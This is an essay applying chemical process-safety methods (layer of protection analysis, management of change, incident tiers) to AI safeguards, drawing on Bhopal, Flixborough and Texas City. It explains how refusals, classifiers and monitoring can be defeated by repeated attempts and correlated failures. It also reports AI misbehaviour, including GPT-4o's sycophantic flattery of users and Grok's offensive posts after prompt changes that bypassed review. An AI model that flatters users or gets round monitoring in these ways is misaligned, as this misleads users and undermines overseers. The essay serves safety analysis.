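On the night of 2 December 1984, most of the safety systems around a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, central India, were out of action at the same time. Water got into the tank and set off a reaction that heated the contents. About 43 tons of the chemical vaporised and spread over the city, according to Eckerman and Børsen in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*. The official death toll in 1991 was 3,928, but Eckerman and Børsen think it more likely that at least 8,000 people died in the first days.

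A cooling system should have kept the tank cold enough to slow any reaction, but it was not in use. The high-temperature alarm did not work, and nobody was logging the temperature. The plant had a spare tank for the liquid, but it wasn't empty. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, was not in use either. Union Carbide reported all this in its own investigation.

The safety equipment was also undersized. A scrubber that can treat only a small leak has a PFD close to 1 for a large one, even in perfect working order, and an analyst who credits it against a large leak fails the test of specificity. The last layers, which should have protected people after the gas escaped, hardly existed. The plant had no emergency plan. The main neighbourhood alarm sounded at about two in the morning, when injured people were already reaching the hospital, and many residents fled downwind.

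If each of four safeguards had a PFD of 0.1 (an invented figure), the formula would give a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four fail. But at Bhopal the failures had a common cause, the budget. The unit had always lost money, and Eckerman and Børsen write that a new manager with orders to save money cut spending on safety. A LOPA worksheet has no row for budget cuts. Chambers and Pearson point out that using a site's failure data assumes good management there, and if a company stops maintaining its safeguards, its data become obsolete. A 1982 audit had warned Union Carbide of 61 hazards at the plant, 30 of them major, but concluded that none needed immediate correction.

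How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide blames a disgruntled worker, while others blame workers who were washing out pipes without first inserting a disc to block the water. The answer matters a great deal for assigning responsibility, but the cooling system and the scrubber were needed for the same purpose either way. Later layers can protect against sabotage as well as error, as long as the saboteur doesn't attack those layers too.

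### The layers around an AI model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that leading AI developers use or are studying. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, usually separate models, screen requests and answers. Some developers also train simple detectors, called probes, on the model's internal activity. Employees review some of the conversations that automatic monitoring flags. Account checks establish who a customer is and which functions that customer may use. The report does not cover the security of the model weights, the main safeguard against theft.

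Each scenario needs its own calculation because these safeguards don't all apply to every one. Weight security is the only substantial layer in a LOPA of theft, since a thief who has copied the weights can avoid the other safeguards. An open-weight release has even less protection. The following illustrative calculation, in which every value is invented, covers attempted misuse of a hosted model through its ordinary service.

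| Step | Value | Frequency after this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone makes a serious attempt to get help with a weapon | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| Account checks fail to keep that person out | 0.5 | 5 a year |
| The model fails to refuse | 0.1 | 0.5 a year |
| The classifier fails to block the answer | 0.1 | 0.05 a year |
| Monitoring and human review fail to stop the person in time | 0.1 | 0.005 a year |

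The result is one success every 200 years. Hardly anyone should believe it, but working out why is useful.

The refusal and the classifier may not be independent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier can be another instance of the same model it is guarding. A request that the model misreads as innocent could then get past the classifier for the same reason. If half the requests that get past the refusal also get past the classifier, the classifier's PFD in this calculation is 0.5 and the developer should expect a success every 40 years. Using a different model helps, but perhaps less than expected, because developers train their models on much of the same text and may draw their examples of harm from the same list. Every layer would then miss any kind of harm that isn't on the list. A developer can measure this dependence by collecting the requests that got past the refusal and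 counting how many the classifier catches. This is far easier than measuring it in a chemical plant, where engineers would have to wait for two valves to stick.

Classifiers also use computing time and delay the model's answers, so an AI company has a reason to scale them back, much as Bhopal's manager had a reason to switch off a refrigeration unit. One cost-cutting programme could weaken several of the protections in the table at once.

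### Measuring how often AI safeguards fail

The table also needs failure rates, but AI safeguards have little track record, as Ziosi and colleagues found. A track record is hard to build because a company may replace its model within months, and the record starts over with each replacement.

Testers do publish figures, but in a different unit. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is an improvement of about 40 times, although every system tested still had some weakness. Manufacturers rate safes the same way, by the minutes a skilled person with tools needs to get in. The measure is useful, but no one can convert it to a PFD without knowing how many of the people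 who want to misuse a model would keep trying for several hours.

A developer could instead count successes in a large set of test attempts. If 300 attempts all fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To show that the chance is below 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row. But this calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what real attackers will try, and real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed.

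The process engineer's formula, λτ/2, works well for simpler failures. Suppose that someone accidentally disables a filter about twice a year (an invented rate) when changing the software. Customers wouldn't complain, so this is a hidden failure. If the company checks once a month that the filter still blocks a known harmful request, the formula gives an average PFD of about 1 in 12. An automatic check every hour lowers it to about 1 in 9,000. No refinery could test a relief valve that often, so AI companies can do better here than chemical plants. However, the check shows only that the filter is on, and people may still be able to get round it.

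### People who try again

In a chemical plant, a demand on a safeguard is a single event. The pressure rises, the valve opens or sticks, and the accident is over or under way. A person who fails to get help from a model can simply ask again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

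In the table, the refusal and the classifier together let 1 attempt in 100 through. If every serious user tries 100 times, their combined PFD is 0.63, and the expected frequency rises from one success every 200 years to about one every three years. Including the shared failures raises it further, to about one every two years.

Assuming that attempts are independent could make the estimate too high or too low. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same request will block the hundredth identical attempt if it blocked the first. A person who learns from each refusal has a better than 63 per cent chance of getting through, and for anyone who is told a working method the PFD is close to 1.

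Retrying makes an attacker easier to detect, because a customer who makes 100 suspicious requests leaves 100 records. Monitoring that looks at an account's whole history should therefore work better against people who keep trying than against those who succeed within a few attempts, and the table's fixed value of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic for someone who makes all 100 attempts from one account. This is a good argument for spending on monitoring before adding another classifier. Developers also need to monitor models working as agents, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, that this layer is weakening as models improve.

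### Acceptable risk

A LOPA needs a risk target, which the calculation can't supply. Most of the 15 fuel depot studies used one in a million a year, but Chambers and colleagues found that several did not make clear what the risk was or who faced it. One study applied its target to an accident that could kill between 10 and 50 people. The reviewers objected that a company should also consider the risk to the whole group, which often calls for stronger protection.

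The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published compares the risks accepted in other fields with experts' estimates of the risk from AI. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, from a single source, at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person, which is close to the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, and everyone involved knows it. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

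The essay acknowledges that this comparison is loose. The survey figure covers a whole field over an unstated period, while the refinery figure is for one source in one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. The survey figure is also an average of opinions, not a calculation from an initiating event and layers of protection. The engineer's narrower complaint is harder to answer. Managers in older industries see the inherent risk, the proposed actions and the residual risk together, but the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports now address the overall level of risk, and the Frontier Model Forum says that some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to turn tests of safeguards into residual risk estimates.

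*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn a risk target into a decision. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. It then chooses a key risk indicator, usually a measure of capability, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of these three determines the third.

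Suppose, to use invented numbers in LOPA terms, that the tolerance is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, ten people a year make a serious attempt, and the model's help raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, that help would cause an extra 0.1 catastrophes a year, so the safeguards need a combined PFD of 0.001. If the next model raises the chance by five points, they need a PFD of 0.0002. If the best achievable PFD is 0.01, the developer has to solve for capability instead, and can tolerate a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will usually have to solve for capability, because they have few safeguards against the worst risks and can more easily vary what the model can do. Where safeguards can't reach the required level, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until the safeguards can.

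The layers in the earlier table have a combined PFD of 0.0005, so they would meet the first of these requirements. With 100 attempts per person, the combined PFD is 0.03, which would be about 30 times too high.

To estimate the middle terms, Campos and colleagues would break a scenario into steps and survey experts about each. They might ask, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Results on tests built from such tasks could then be related to real-world risk. In the framework's fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would require a stated level of security for its weights, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that linking test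 results to risk in this way is still difficult with current methods.

Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as aviation authorities do, since the public bears the risk. One of their sample tolerances, given only as an illustration, is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would amount to a 65 per cent chance. Writing down a tolerance allows people to see the risk and reject it, as many would in this case.

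### Whether rough numbers help

The fuel depot studies support both sides of this question. Their estimates of how often an overfill would lead to disaster, before counting the protection layers, ranged from 2 in 10 million to nearly 4 in 100 a year, a factor of about 180,000. Differences in the fuels and how the sites handled them explain some of this range, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it. The estimated frequency of initiating events was about 12 a year in one study and one in roughly 4,000 years in another.

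The inputs were often weak. Companies copied error rates from a table in the standard without asking whether they suited the site. Some took the chance of ignition from data on offshore platform blowouts. One engineer told the reviewers that the company had always used its figures and that nobody could say where they came from. An AI company would start with even less evidence, and its board could mistake the product of five guesses for a measurement. The company would also have a commercial interest in the answer, and MIRI's engineer remarks that companies facing a shutdown usually try every alternative first, including motivated reasoning.

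Yet 11 of the 15 studies recommended a better shutdown system, typically one that would close the valve without waiting for an operator. Chambers and colleagues thought this a good outcome, considering how many faults they had found. The companies had to write down each safeguard and what it depended on, which revealed the gaps even if the numbers were wrong. The other three studies that found the existing protection already met the target are less comforting, because a company that reaches that conclusion from bad data won't make any improvements.

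An AI developer should therefore trust the calculation more when it shows a need for another safeguard than when it shows that the existing ones are enough. Most of what a LOPA leaves out, such as causes nobody listed, shared failures and people who learn to get around safeguards, makes the true frequency higher than the calculated one. Some omissions make it lower. For example, a person who gets a harmful answer may still fail in the laboratory, but a developer can add that step to the table if it has evidence for it.

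It should also vary each number to see how the result changes. Only one of the 15 fuel studies did this, and for only one variable. In the invented AI example, raising the classifier's PFD from 0.01 to 0.5 changes the result from one success in 2,000 years to one in 40 years, and allowing 100 attempts instead of one changes it even more. A safety team with a month would learn more by finding out how often people retry than by measuring the classifier's PFD to another decimal place.

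## Management of change

The failure rates in a layer of protection analysis apply to the plant as the analysts studied it. If a fitter later swaps a valve or a programmer changes an alarm setting, the analysis may be wrong, and the worksheet will not show it. Management of change is the rule that somebody must review a modification for new hazards and authorise it before anyone makes it. Flixborough is the standard example of what happens without this rule.

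In March 1974 staff at the Flixborough plant found a crack in the fifth of six reactors. The reactors stood in a row, each a little lower than the last, and hot cyclohexane flowed through them under pressure. To keep production going, the managers removed the fifth reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had to be bent, and it had flexible bellows at each end. Staff drew the pipe only in chalk on the workshop floor, and their few calculations did not cover the bends or the bellows. The works engineer had left earlier that year and the company had not found a replacement, so nobody on the site had the training to see what pressure would do to a bent pipe held loosely at both ends.

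The plant restarted within days. The pipe held for two months, then ruptured on Saturday 1 June and released a cloud of cyclohexane, which exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been at work on a weekday.

The change was meant to be temporary, and it probably looked minor because the plant went on doing the same chemistry with five reactors instead of six. A mechanical engineer who spent an hour reviewing it might well have stopped it.

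### The American rule

The current US process safety standard (eCFR) requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect a covered process. Examples in OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management* include a new catalyst, a higher production rate, a revised computer program and an altered alarm. Operators can adjust the process without permission within the limits that the operating procedures set for pressure, temperature and flow. Running outside those limits counts as a change.

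The standard exempts only a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A fitter who replaces a worn steel valve with an identical one needs no review. Replacing it with a brass valve does need review, because ammonia, for instance, can crack brass. But the exemption depends heavily on how much the specification covers. If it lists only a "two-inch valve", the brass valve satisfies it and is exempt too.

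For every other change, the employer's procedure must address the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any revisions to the operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. OSHA suggests matching the effort to the change. A checklist and one authorised person may be enough for a minor change that everybody understands, while a complex one may call for a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Temporary changes go through the same procedure. OSHA wants a time limit on each, because a temporary change that nobody tracks tends to become permanent. It also wants a check at the end that staff have put everything back.

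Before the process restarts, the employer must also train everyone whose work the change affects. The employer must correct the drawings and procedures as well, and the next hazard study will rely on those drawings.

If the modification was large enough to change the recorded process safety information, it must also pass a pre-startup safety review. Before any hazardous chemical enters the process, reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, that the operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are ready, that the management of change requirements have been met and that the operators have finished their training. This review examines the equipment as built, after the first review has assessed the plan. At Flixborough, a pre-startup reviewer would have had only a chalk drawing to compare with the equipment.

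Staffing changes can matter as much as equipment changes. The law firm Fisher Phillips points to a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions may need a management of change review. The firm guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read it. The missing engineer at Flixborough and the budget cuts at Bhopal would both have been candidates for such a review.

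### The catalyst at Moerdijk

These procedures begin when somebody proposes a change. But in the 2014 explosion at Shell's plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, the most important change was in the materials supplied to the plant.

In Leveson's account, the crew was restarting a unit after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets. During start-up, they warmed the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, so everyone believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. But the catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the new catalyst and gave off gas.

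Liquid then rose too high in a separation vessel, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during start-up, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

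Even fresh pellets of the usual catalyst are a replacement in kind only if the specification fixes their composition and somebody checks each delivery against it. Shell had some warning, because the altered catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions had prevented an explosion. Leveson could not establish from the accident report whether the people who analysed Moerdijk's hazards knew about those incidents.

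According to Leveson, companies have procedures for planned changes but too often skip them, while unplanned changes need a different remedy. During the hazard analysis, analysts write down their assumptions and attach to each one an indicator that warns them when it stops being true. At Moerdijk, the assumption was that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, and the indicator would have been any change in the catalyst's composition. The chemical industry more often counts leaks, but Leveson says leak counts would not have revealed the rising risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

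It is easy to identify the assumption that mattered after an explosion. A plant depends on thousands of assumptions, and the most dangerous may be the ones nobody thinks to write down. Moerdijk is a fairly favourable case for the method, though, because someone had once tested this assumption, so a careful analyst could have found it on file.

### Changing a model without building a new one

AI developers can alter a hazard in more ways than a plant manager can, and most of these ways take less time. None of the changes below requires training a new model from scratch.

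| Change | Possible effect on the hazard | Assumption it can break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Adds knowledge, or weakens refusals as a side effect | The model still refuses what it refused in testing |
| New system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | Alters behaviour for every user at once | The instructions in use are the ones the company tested |
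| New tools | Lets the model act as well as answer | The model can only produce text |
| Memory between sessions | Lets a user spread a harmful project over weeks | Each conversation starts afresh |
| More computing time per answer | Raises capability | The testers gave the model as much time as users will have |
| New group of users | Brings in people with other skills and aims | Attempts at misuse stay near the estimated rate |
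| Internal use | Gives the model access to the developer's own systems | Only outside customers need guarding against |

The example in the last row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access and built new tests.

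Several of these assumptions should be easy to monitor with Leveson's indicators. A program can compare the live system prompt with the approved one every few minutes, and raise an alarm if somebody connects a tool that isn't on the list. But people have to investigate assumptions about what outsiders know, such as the assumption that nobody has found a new way around a refusal.

### A change form for an AI agent

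OSHA suggests that employers use a form to process changes. Suppose a developer hosts an agent that repairs customers' software, and wants to let it work on one task for eight hours instead of 30 minutes. All the entries on the developer's form are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Change and purpose | Raise the time limit from 30 minutes to 8 hours, so that the agent can finish large repairs |
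| Technical basis | In trials it finished 35 per cent of large repairs in 30 minutes and 62 per cent in 8 hours |
| Effect on hazards | The cyberattack tests allowed only 1 hour per task, so their results may be too low; a longer run also gives the agent more chances to act outside its instructions |
| Review before approval | Repeat the cyberattack tests at 8 hours; study what happens if staff need to stop a run at night |
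| Documents | Revise the safety case, the monitoring procedure and the notes for customers |
| Training | Practise stopping a run with each shift |
| Duration | 30 days, for 200 approved customers; the old limit then returns unless the reviewers extend the trial |
| Check before launch | Confirm that only those customers have the new limit, and that a test run stops when staff stop it |
| Authorisation | Heads of product and safety, both required |

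The second row provides both the commercial case for the change and the best evidence that the old hazard analysis is out of date. An agent that completes nearly twice as many difficult repairs has probably also become better at finding flaws in software. A reviewer who saw only the product team's half of the form would see the figure only as an improvement.

Replacement in kind is a narrow category for AI systems. Moving the same weights to new servers of the same type would qualify if all the settings matched and a fixed set of prompts gave the same answers as before. Renewing an expired access key with the same permissions would also qualify. A new version of the classifier would not, even with a better average score, because it might let through some requests that the old one caught.

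Plant engineers judge replacements against a design specification, and AI developers are starting to write similar documents. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the European code must describe how they intend their models to operate. Reviewers can then compare a new version of a model with that description. This check is less thorough than measuring every dimension of a valve, because developers can only sample a model's behaviour and may miss whatever changed.

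### Three companies' changes

OpenAI had such a specification, its published Model Spec, in April 2025 but shipped an update to GPT-4o that departed from it. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that the Model Spec discouraged.

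OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the review. Engineers had developed several improvements separately, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company ran automated tests on the combined model, had experienced staff talk to it, checked for harms that a malicious user might cause, and tried the update on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version.

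None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. This is probably its most important change, because letting an uneasy expert stop a launch might catch faults that the new sycophancy test is not designed to detect.

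The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A chemical plant cannot reverse an explosion, so the ability to recover this quickly is an advantage of hosted models. However, the Sunday patch was itself a change, which staff made at night and under pressure. Companies need a short emergency procedure for such changes that still involves a second person.

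At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes and altered the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI admitted the circumvention in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, but has not named the person. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of the prompts for outside comment. It did not explain how the change had got past the review. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

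Publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent the next failure. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in July, after xAI updated its published instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The company's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update to other code had brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. If that is right, staff had retired the instructions without removing them. OSHA's check that a temporary change has been removed is meant to catch this kind of lapse.

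A software company can enforce the rule that a second person must approve each change better than a refinery can. Anyone with a spanner can alter a pipe, but a server can be configured to reject any prompt that lacks the second approval. The company still has to ensure that nobody, including the chief executive, can switch that requirement off.

In the spring of 2026 three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got through a more elaborate process in six weeks. None involved retraining the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

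- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March it began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at programming. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

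The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and everyday use by staff. InfoQ (2026) points out that employees were using different builds from the public, which is like inspecting a different plant from the one in operation. One customer, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic did not confirm all of her findings, but the symptoms were similar.

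The brevity instruction had passed weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set that Anthropic ran afterwards showed a 3 per cent drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent solves 70 per cent of tasks before a change and 67 per cent after it. With 200 random tasks for each version, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point gap. Testers would need nearly 3,800 tasks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level, though fewer if they ran both versions on the same tasks.

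Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the public build, and release riskier changes gradually, with "soak periods" to watch for trouble. It also found that a newer Claude model, given enough of the surrounding code, spotted the memory bug that human reviewers had missed. Automated review could make it practical to examine far more changes, though an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the model it is reviewing.

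Users noticed the faults in these updates because they ran into them every day, but none of those faults was a dangerous capability. Nobody would complain if a change made a model slightly more useful to someone building a weapon, so gradual release helps much less with that kind of fault. At the invented rate used earlier, ten serious attempts at misuse a year, a company that gives an update to 1 per cent of users for a week should expect about 0.002 attempts during the trial. It would have to run the trial for ten years to expect one. For rare misuse, the company has to test before release, with testers who deliberately try to misuse the model.

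### When a developer must reassess a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats some changes to an existing model like a new release. It applies to significant changes in how the company deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if they make the earlier assessments inapplicable. It also covers incremental updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected.

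In Europe, developers of the most advanced models can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The suggested triggers include elapsed time, training compute, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, and what its surroundings allow it to do. These triggers cover most of the changes in the table above, and testing at these points is considerably better than waiting for the next model.

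Signatories must also carry out a full risk assessment before they first put a model on the market and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, again before a significant update. Under the code's Measure 7.6, this applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for instance by further training, new tools or more computing per answer. The developer can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

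The code's nearest equivalent to replacement in kind is its category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, which reduces what the developer has to do. An example framework that METR (2025) drafted for companies includes a section on this category. The comparison considers benchmark scores and known differences, such as a new architecture. Benchmark scores are a weaker basis for comparison than a specification, as GPT-4o's good results before its launch suggest.

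### Deciding which changes are significant

"Significant" and "materially" leave the developer to judge its own update. Companies have tried numerical thresholds instead. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model was four times ahead in "effective compute" (computing adjusted for better methods) or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind aimed that year to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The two companies chose different thresholds for much the same hazard, and neither set would have triggered a test on the day a company added a new tool.

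Small changes can also add up. If a company accepts any update that weakens a safeguard by less than 3 per cent, and makes 20 such updates in a year (again invented), the safeguard could lose up to 46 per cent of its strength without any update failing review. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline would avoid this. Chemical plants have a similar backstop because they repeat the hazard study periodically, but a hosted model would need a new study every few months.

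Frequent updates make thorough review more work. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, too many for a full HAZOP each time. If the safety team studies every prompt edit that closely, the engineers will start describing their edits as replacements in kind, which are exempt from management-of-change review.

A better approach is to set operating limits, as chemical plants do. A developer could test a model in advance with the longest running time, the most tools and the largest memory it expects to allow, then let engineers make changes within that range using only a checklist. An engineer who wanted to let the model run for eight hours would check whether anyone had tested it for that long. The European code already has a related requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises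 it as requiring tests to match both the expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse the model, with measures such as varying the computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The range would have to be fairly narrow because testers can't try every combination inside it, and AI developers lack the kind of physical understanding that engineers use to set a plant's limits.

A developer's internal procedures don't cover changes that other people make. A business customer writes its own system prompt, connects its own tools and may offer the model to its own users. The developer can require customers to report certain changes, and it can see some of them in its logs, but it won't see what the customer's software does with the model's answers. California's and New York's laws don't require customers to review such changes, because they place duties only on developers.

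The developer of an open-weight model has to review it before release, and the review has to cover the changes that downloaders are likely to make. If the review misses one, the developer can't restore the old version on other people's computers.

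## Incidents, near misses and warning indicators

A company that reviews every change can still miss a slow decline in its safeguards, and a clean accident record won't reveal it. Suppose a plant's risk is one explosion every 100 years on average (the figures here are invented). It has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. If neglect quadruples the risk, that chance is still 67 per cent. Companies therefore also count smaller events that happen more often. BP did this at its Texas City refinery, but most of what it counted had little to do with explosions.

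### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at a BP refinery were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They pumped liquid into a distillation tower for about three hours without drawing any off. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower and gave a false reading, and a high-level alarm failed. Liquid overflowed from the tower, ran through the relief valves into an old drum and shot out of the drum's open stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit.

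Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, pointed out that the injury rates that had reassured BP's managers covered slips, falls and vehicle accidents (*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Oil & Gas Journal). Measures that reduce those injuries, such as handrails and seat belts, don't fix a broken level gauge. Merritt feared that relying on injury rates in this way was widespread in the American process industry (*BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety*, ICIS, 2007).

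BP had more relevant evidence. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes earlier overfillings of the tower, a 2002 study that warned of a major accident at the site, and further budget cuts in 2005. The refinery's key risks for that year included "Texas City kills someone". Leveson adds that audits had identified serious risks but had not led to action, and that the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors.

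The regulator, OSHA, had a similar blind spot. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Board criticized OSHA for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Such a policy tends to miss plants that have few injuries but are at risk of a major accident, such as a tower overflowing. OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

At the Board's urging, BP also commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined BP's five American refineries and found the confusion between personal and process safety at all of them. It recommended that BP develop indicators of process safety, including some that would give warning before an accident.

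### Counting small events

The Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) to help write a standard for such measures. API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, which sorts events into four tiers.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a threshold amount | 25 kg of chlorine escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Smaller releases | 2.5 kg of chlorine escapes outdoors within an hour |
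| 3 | Challenges to the safeguards | The automatic shutdown system activates, or a vessel exceeds its safe temperature |
| 4 | Weaknesses in everyday management | A valve test is overdue, or an action from a hazard study is unfinished |

Companies use common definitions for the top two tiers of indicators, so outsiders can compare one company with another. The lower tiers are mainly for a site's own use, because each plant has different safeguards.

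Tier 3 events are worth counting because they can reveal a rising accident risk before any accident occurs. Suppose a shutdown system activates twice a year and has a PFD of 0.001 (again invented). The plant should expect an accident every 500 years. If the system begins to activate eight times a year, the expected interval falls to 125 years. The accident record would be too sparse to show this change, but the activation count would show it within a year, since a system that averages two activations a year would reach eight or more by chance in only about one year in 900. Tier 4 gives an even earlier warning, since an overdue test leaves more time for a safeguard to fail unnoticed.

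Small events help predict a major accident only when they are part of the sequence that leads to one, as an activation of the shutdown system is and a sprained ankle is not. Leveson objects to leak counts because leaks often fall outside that sequence too. An assumption behind a design can stop being true without anything leaking.

That is a strong argument against relying on Tiers 1 and 2, but a weaker one against the lower tiers, because a Tier 3 count would have included the earlier overfillings at Texas City. At Moerdijk, however, the operators expected alarms during start-up, so they might have learned little from a few more. A Tier 4 record could also have listed every hazard study as complete even though the studies relied on tests of the old catalyst. A plant therefore needs both counts of challenges to its safeguards and checks on its most important assumptions.

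Staff can also make any of these counts look better by reporting less. A rise in reported near misses may mean that the plant is becoming more dangerous or that staff are no longer afraid to report. A manager who earns a bonus for a low count has little reason to find out which.

### Investigators who can't punish

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The US process safety standard requires employers to begin investigating a near miss within 48 hours if it could reasonably have become a catastrophic release. Aviation does more to encourage reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

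After an accident, a separate body investigates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, describes itself as an independent agency that determines probable causes and recommends ways to prevent a recurrence. Congress modeled the Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB. It can demand documents and testimony but cannot issue fines, and the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

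Keeping investigators separate from the regulator encourages witnesses to talk and lets the investigators criticise the regulator. OSHA could hardly have been relied on to identify its own inspection policy as part of the problem at Texas City. The drawback is that nobody has to follow the investigators' recommendations, as OSHA's inaction on reactive chemicals shows. Publishing the lessons of an accident also does not guarantee that a company will apply them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), written for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, connects that accident with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

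### Four tiers for an AI developer

The same scheme could work for AI with different events in each row.

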